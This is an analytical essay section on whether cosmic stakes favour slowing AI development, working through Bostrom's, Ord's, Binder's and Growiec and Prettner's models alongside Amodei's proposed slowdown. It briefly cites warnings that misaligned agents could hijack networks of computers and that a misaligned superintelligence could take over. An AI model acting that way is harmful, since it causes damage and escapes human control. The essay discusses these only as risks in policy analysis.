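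## What cosmic stakes imply about the speed of AI development

Bostrom argued in *Astronomical Waste* that reducing risk matters more than speed, even though every second of delay in building superintelligence loses potential lives. Never settling the galaxies would lose far more than settling them late, so a small increase in risk can outweigh a large gain in speed.

### One percentage point against ten million years

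Bostrom writes that reducing existential risk by a single percentage point would be worth "a delay of over 10 million years". His reason is that galaxies last for billions of years, but he doesn't show the calculation. If the Virgo Supercluster could support his 10²³ biological people for a billion years, and each of them lived for a century, then 10²³ people would live in each of 10 million centuries, or 10³⁰ in total. One percentage point of that is 10²⁸ lives. Each century of delay means 10²³ fewer lives, so losing 10²⁸ would take 100,000 centuries, or 10 million years. If the galaxies stay usable for longer, the acceptable delay grows in proportion.

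Bostrom measures the loss from delay in time, while Ord measures it in galaxies and estimates that each year of delay loses one part in 5 billion. At that rate, reducing the chance of losing the endowment by one percentage point would justify a delay of up to 50 million years. A two-year slowdown would lose 4 parts in 10 billion of the endowment by Ord's estimate, or 2 parts in a billion by Bostrom's method. It would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of losing the endowment by more than that. If it reduced the chance by one percentage point, the gain would be 25 million times the loss on Ord's figures.

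The same test applies to speeding up. If a company brought superintelligence forward by a year but raised the chance of losing everything by one in a billion, the expected loss would be five times the gain.

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a slowdown of about this length. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that "even an extra year or two" before models become critically capable could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it to advance alignment. He is concerned with nearer harms than the loss of other galaxies, and thinks that within six to twelve months, misaligned agents could build lasting networks of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. If he is right about the risk, the cosmic argument favors a slowdown by an enormous margin.

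That margin alone doesn't justify a slowdown, because it would be just as large in the other direction if a slowdown made catastrophe slightly more likely. The lost galaxies matter so little that the case for a slowdown depends almost entirely on whether it lowers the total risk.

### What else could go wrong during a slowdown

Other dangers continue during a slowdown. Ord estimates the risk from natural disasters at only one in 10,000 per century, but over two years that is still 2 in a million, which is 5,000 times the loss from galaxies moving out of reach. If the risk from all other causes were 0.1% per year, and an aligned superintelligence would have removed it, a two-year slowdown would have to cut the risk from AI by about 0.2 percentage points to be worthwhile.

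Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighs these two risks against each other. If b is the yearly risk from everything else and p(t) is the risk from launching the AI in year t, the chance of getting through both is

e^(−bt) × (1 − p(t)).

Waiting to launch superintelligence helps as long as each extra year removes more risk from AI than it adds from other sources. Suppose the risk from AI starts at 20% and safety research cuts it by a tenth every year. If b, the yearly risk from other sources, is 0.1%, the best time to launch is after 29 years, when the risk from AI is just under 1%. If b is 1%, the best time is after 8 years, when the risk from AI is still nearly 9%. Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent.

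A slowdown could also let a less careful developer take the lead. Suppose a careful company is sure to finish first at its present speed, with a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. Slowing down would cut that chance to 5% but might let a rival overtake it, and the rival would have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if it finished first. The slowdown is worthwhile only if the rival's chance of finishing first is less than one in three.

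Amodei therefore insists that China must not overtake the United States and its allies, and wants tighter limits on advanced chip exports. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, doubts that this leaves enough time. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably require an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to give negotiators time, and resume only if China seemed determined to race. An agreement looked far off in September. According to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Donald Trump rejected a slowdown, and China's *Global Times* described the proposal as an attempt to preserve American dominance.

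As a first step, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving later models. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this almost laughably inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of models might be enough to reach a critical level, so the waits would total 84 days. On Ord's figures, that delay would lose less than one galaxy, so the only objection to the 14-day wait is that researchers can do little in that time.

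### When a pause becomes permanent

The third danger is that a temporary pause never ends. If people never settled other galaxies as a result, they would lose nearly the whole endowment. By Bostrom's definition, that would be an existential catastrophe even if everyone on Earth lived well. A 1% chance of this would cancel out a one-percentage-point reduction in the risk from AI.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) describes how the launch of superintelligence could be delayed indefinitely without anyone intending it. Officials could postpone each launch date as it arrived, much as a swimmer who has decided to get into cold water may keep waiting another minute. If the people in charge were always fairly young and healthy, each new group would have its own reasons to wait. Bostrom expects competition to prevent this in most cases, and worries more about a single dominant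 developer or an international body with wide discretion.

However, the galaxies lost during a ban would matter only if it lasted an extraordinarily long time. A thousand-year ban would put only about one in 5 million reachable galaxies out of reach. The greater danger is that something else would destroy civilisation during the ban. If the yearly risk were 0.1%, civilisation would have only a 37% chance of surviving a thousand years. A ban would stop space settlement only if settlement required superintelligence or the ban also held back other technologies. A later generation could lift the ban, but nobody could undo a takeover by a misaligned superintelligence. A ban would also postpone any lock-in that advanced AI might bring.

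These possibilities make a badly designed pause risky. They are a reason to prefer slowdowns that have an end date, include the main rivals and produce a lot of safety research, not a reason to race. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the chance of disaster from AI depends on what developers and governments do, and is not fixed like the odds in a roll of the dice. Two extra years would therefore not reduce the risk if nobody did anything differently during them.

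### If only people now alive count

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* asks when superintelligence should arrive if only the interests of people now alive count, as on a person-affecting view. He had noted in 2003 that such a view would give speed more weight, because living people can benefit only if they survive long enough. The later paper compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and a successful superintelligence might cure disease and ageing.

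His simplest model compares launching now with never launching. Without superintelligence, people live another 40 years on average. With it, they keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives them about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching gives people more years on average when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below about 97%. If the gain were only 20 extra years, the limit would fall to 33%.

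Few people think the only choice is between now and never, so Bostrom also lets the risk fall while people wait. If it starts at p₀ and falls at a continuous rate r, the best time to launch is

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)],

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1 in 40) and m₁ is the rate afterwards (1 in 1,400). If the result is negative, it is best to launch at once.

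The next table applies this formula and Binder's to the same invented example, in which the risk from AI starts at 20% and falls by a tenth every year.

| What counts | Yearly cost of waiting | Risk from AI at launch | Best wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cosmic endowment, with no other dangers | 2 in 10 billion | 2 in a billion | 175 years |
| The cosmic endowment, with other dangers at 0.1% per year | 0.1% | 0.9% | 29 years |
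| The cosmic endowment, with other dangers at 1% per year | 1% | 8.7% | 8 years |
| Years of life for people now alive | 2.5% | 18.6% | 8 months |

The main difference between the rows is how much is lost by waiting a year. For someone who counts only people now alive, the main loss is the ordinary deaths that occur in that time, such as those from old age. On the cosmic view these deaths hardly count as a loss from waiting, because civilisation continues and can still settle the galaxies.

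Even so, Amodei's slowdown might pass Bostrom's test. In this example, a two-year delay is worthwhile for people now alive if it cuts the risk from 20% to about 16%. If it cut the risk to 10%, the average person could expect to live about 80 years longer than with an immediate launch. Amodei also sees reasons for speed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he says that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

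Bostrom's model also exaggerates the harm of short delays. Its constant death rate of 1 in 40 per year gives the right average remaining life of 40 years, but it implies that about 205 million of today's 8.2 billion people will die in the next year. About 62 million actually will, at 170,000 a day. Most people now alive will die decades from now, so they can wait longer than the model implies. With realistic death rates, the two-year delay would need to cut the risk by only a little over one percentage point, and the best wait in the last row would be closer to ten years than eight months.

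More complex versions of the model give similar results. Discounting later years of life by 3% a year lengthens the wait in the example to about two and a half years, because it shrinks the value of a very long life. If life after superintelligence would also be much better, discounting can shorten the wait, since impatient people want the improvement sooner. The old, the sick and the poor have more reason to hurry than the young and comfortable. If a treatment for ageing seemed likely to arrive without superintelligence, most people could wait for decades without losing much.

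In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom also considers when a pause would do the most good. He expects safety research to progress fastest once developers have a system capable of becoming a superintelligence, because they can then study it directly. He therefore suggests moving quickly to that point and pausing before full deployment, usually for months or a few years. This depends on developers being able to contain the system and willing to stop. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as a call for acceleration, a position he finds abhorrent. Bostrom is more cautious in his preface to the forum version, where he warns that the paper leaves out factors needed to decide what is best overall.

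### Richer lives or longer ones?

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach almost the opposite conclusion without relying on cosmic stakes. They imagine a benevolent planner deciding whether to develop AI that can do all economically valuable work. Without it, consumption grows by 1.75% a year. With it, growth might reach 30%, but the AI might also cause human extinction. The planner discounts future welfare by 3% a year and values consumption C according to

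u(C) = (C^(1−θ) − 1)/(1 − θ),

where a higher θ means that extra consumption adds less. In the main case θ is 1.5, and the planner accepts at most a 0.28% chance of immediate extinction. If θ is 1, which makes u the logarithm of consumption, the limit rises to about 45%.

The limit changes so much because when θ is 1.5, welfare can never exceed 2, however rich people become. C measures consumption as a multiple of what people need to survive, and the published results fit the formulas only if people today consume about 47,000 times that amount. They would then already have 99.5% of the highest possible welfare, so growth could add almost nothing. If they consumed only ten times what they need to survive, the same formulas would allow a 20% risk, so the 0.28% figure is much less secure than it looks.

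The planner's 3% annual discount rate removes nearly all of the cosmic stakes. Welfare a thousand years from now counts for about a ten-trillionth as much as welfare today, and after about 1,770 years even 10²³ people would count for less than one person now. The planner would even accept certain extinction 196 years after an AI takeover in return for 30% growth until then, which someone who cared about other galaxies would consider a terrible trade.

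| Calculation | Highest acceptable chance of extinction, if the choice is now or never |
|---|---|
| Growiec and Prettner, θ = 1.5 | 0.28% |
| The same, if people consume ten times what they need | 20% |
| Bostrom, if people gain 20 years | 33% |
| Growiec and Prettner, θ = 1 | 45% |
| Bostrom, if people live for 1,400 years | 97% |
| The cosmic endowment, if never launching means never settling | Just under 100% |

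The gap between 0.28% and 97% comes mostly from what people would gain. In Growiec and Prettner's model, people get richer but soon have nearly all the benefit that wealth can give them, whereas in Bostrom's they get 35 times as many years to live. Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that AI might also reduce deaths from other causes, and that this would make the gamble more attractive.

Cosmic stakes favour waiting if people can delay the launch while the risk from AI falls. In the example with other dangers at 0.1% a year, they favour waiting 29 years. Cosmic stakes seem to justify almost any gamble, as in the last row, only if people must choose between launching now and never launching, because never settling the galaxies would lose them just as surely as a misaligned AI would.
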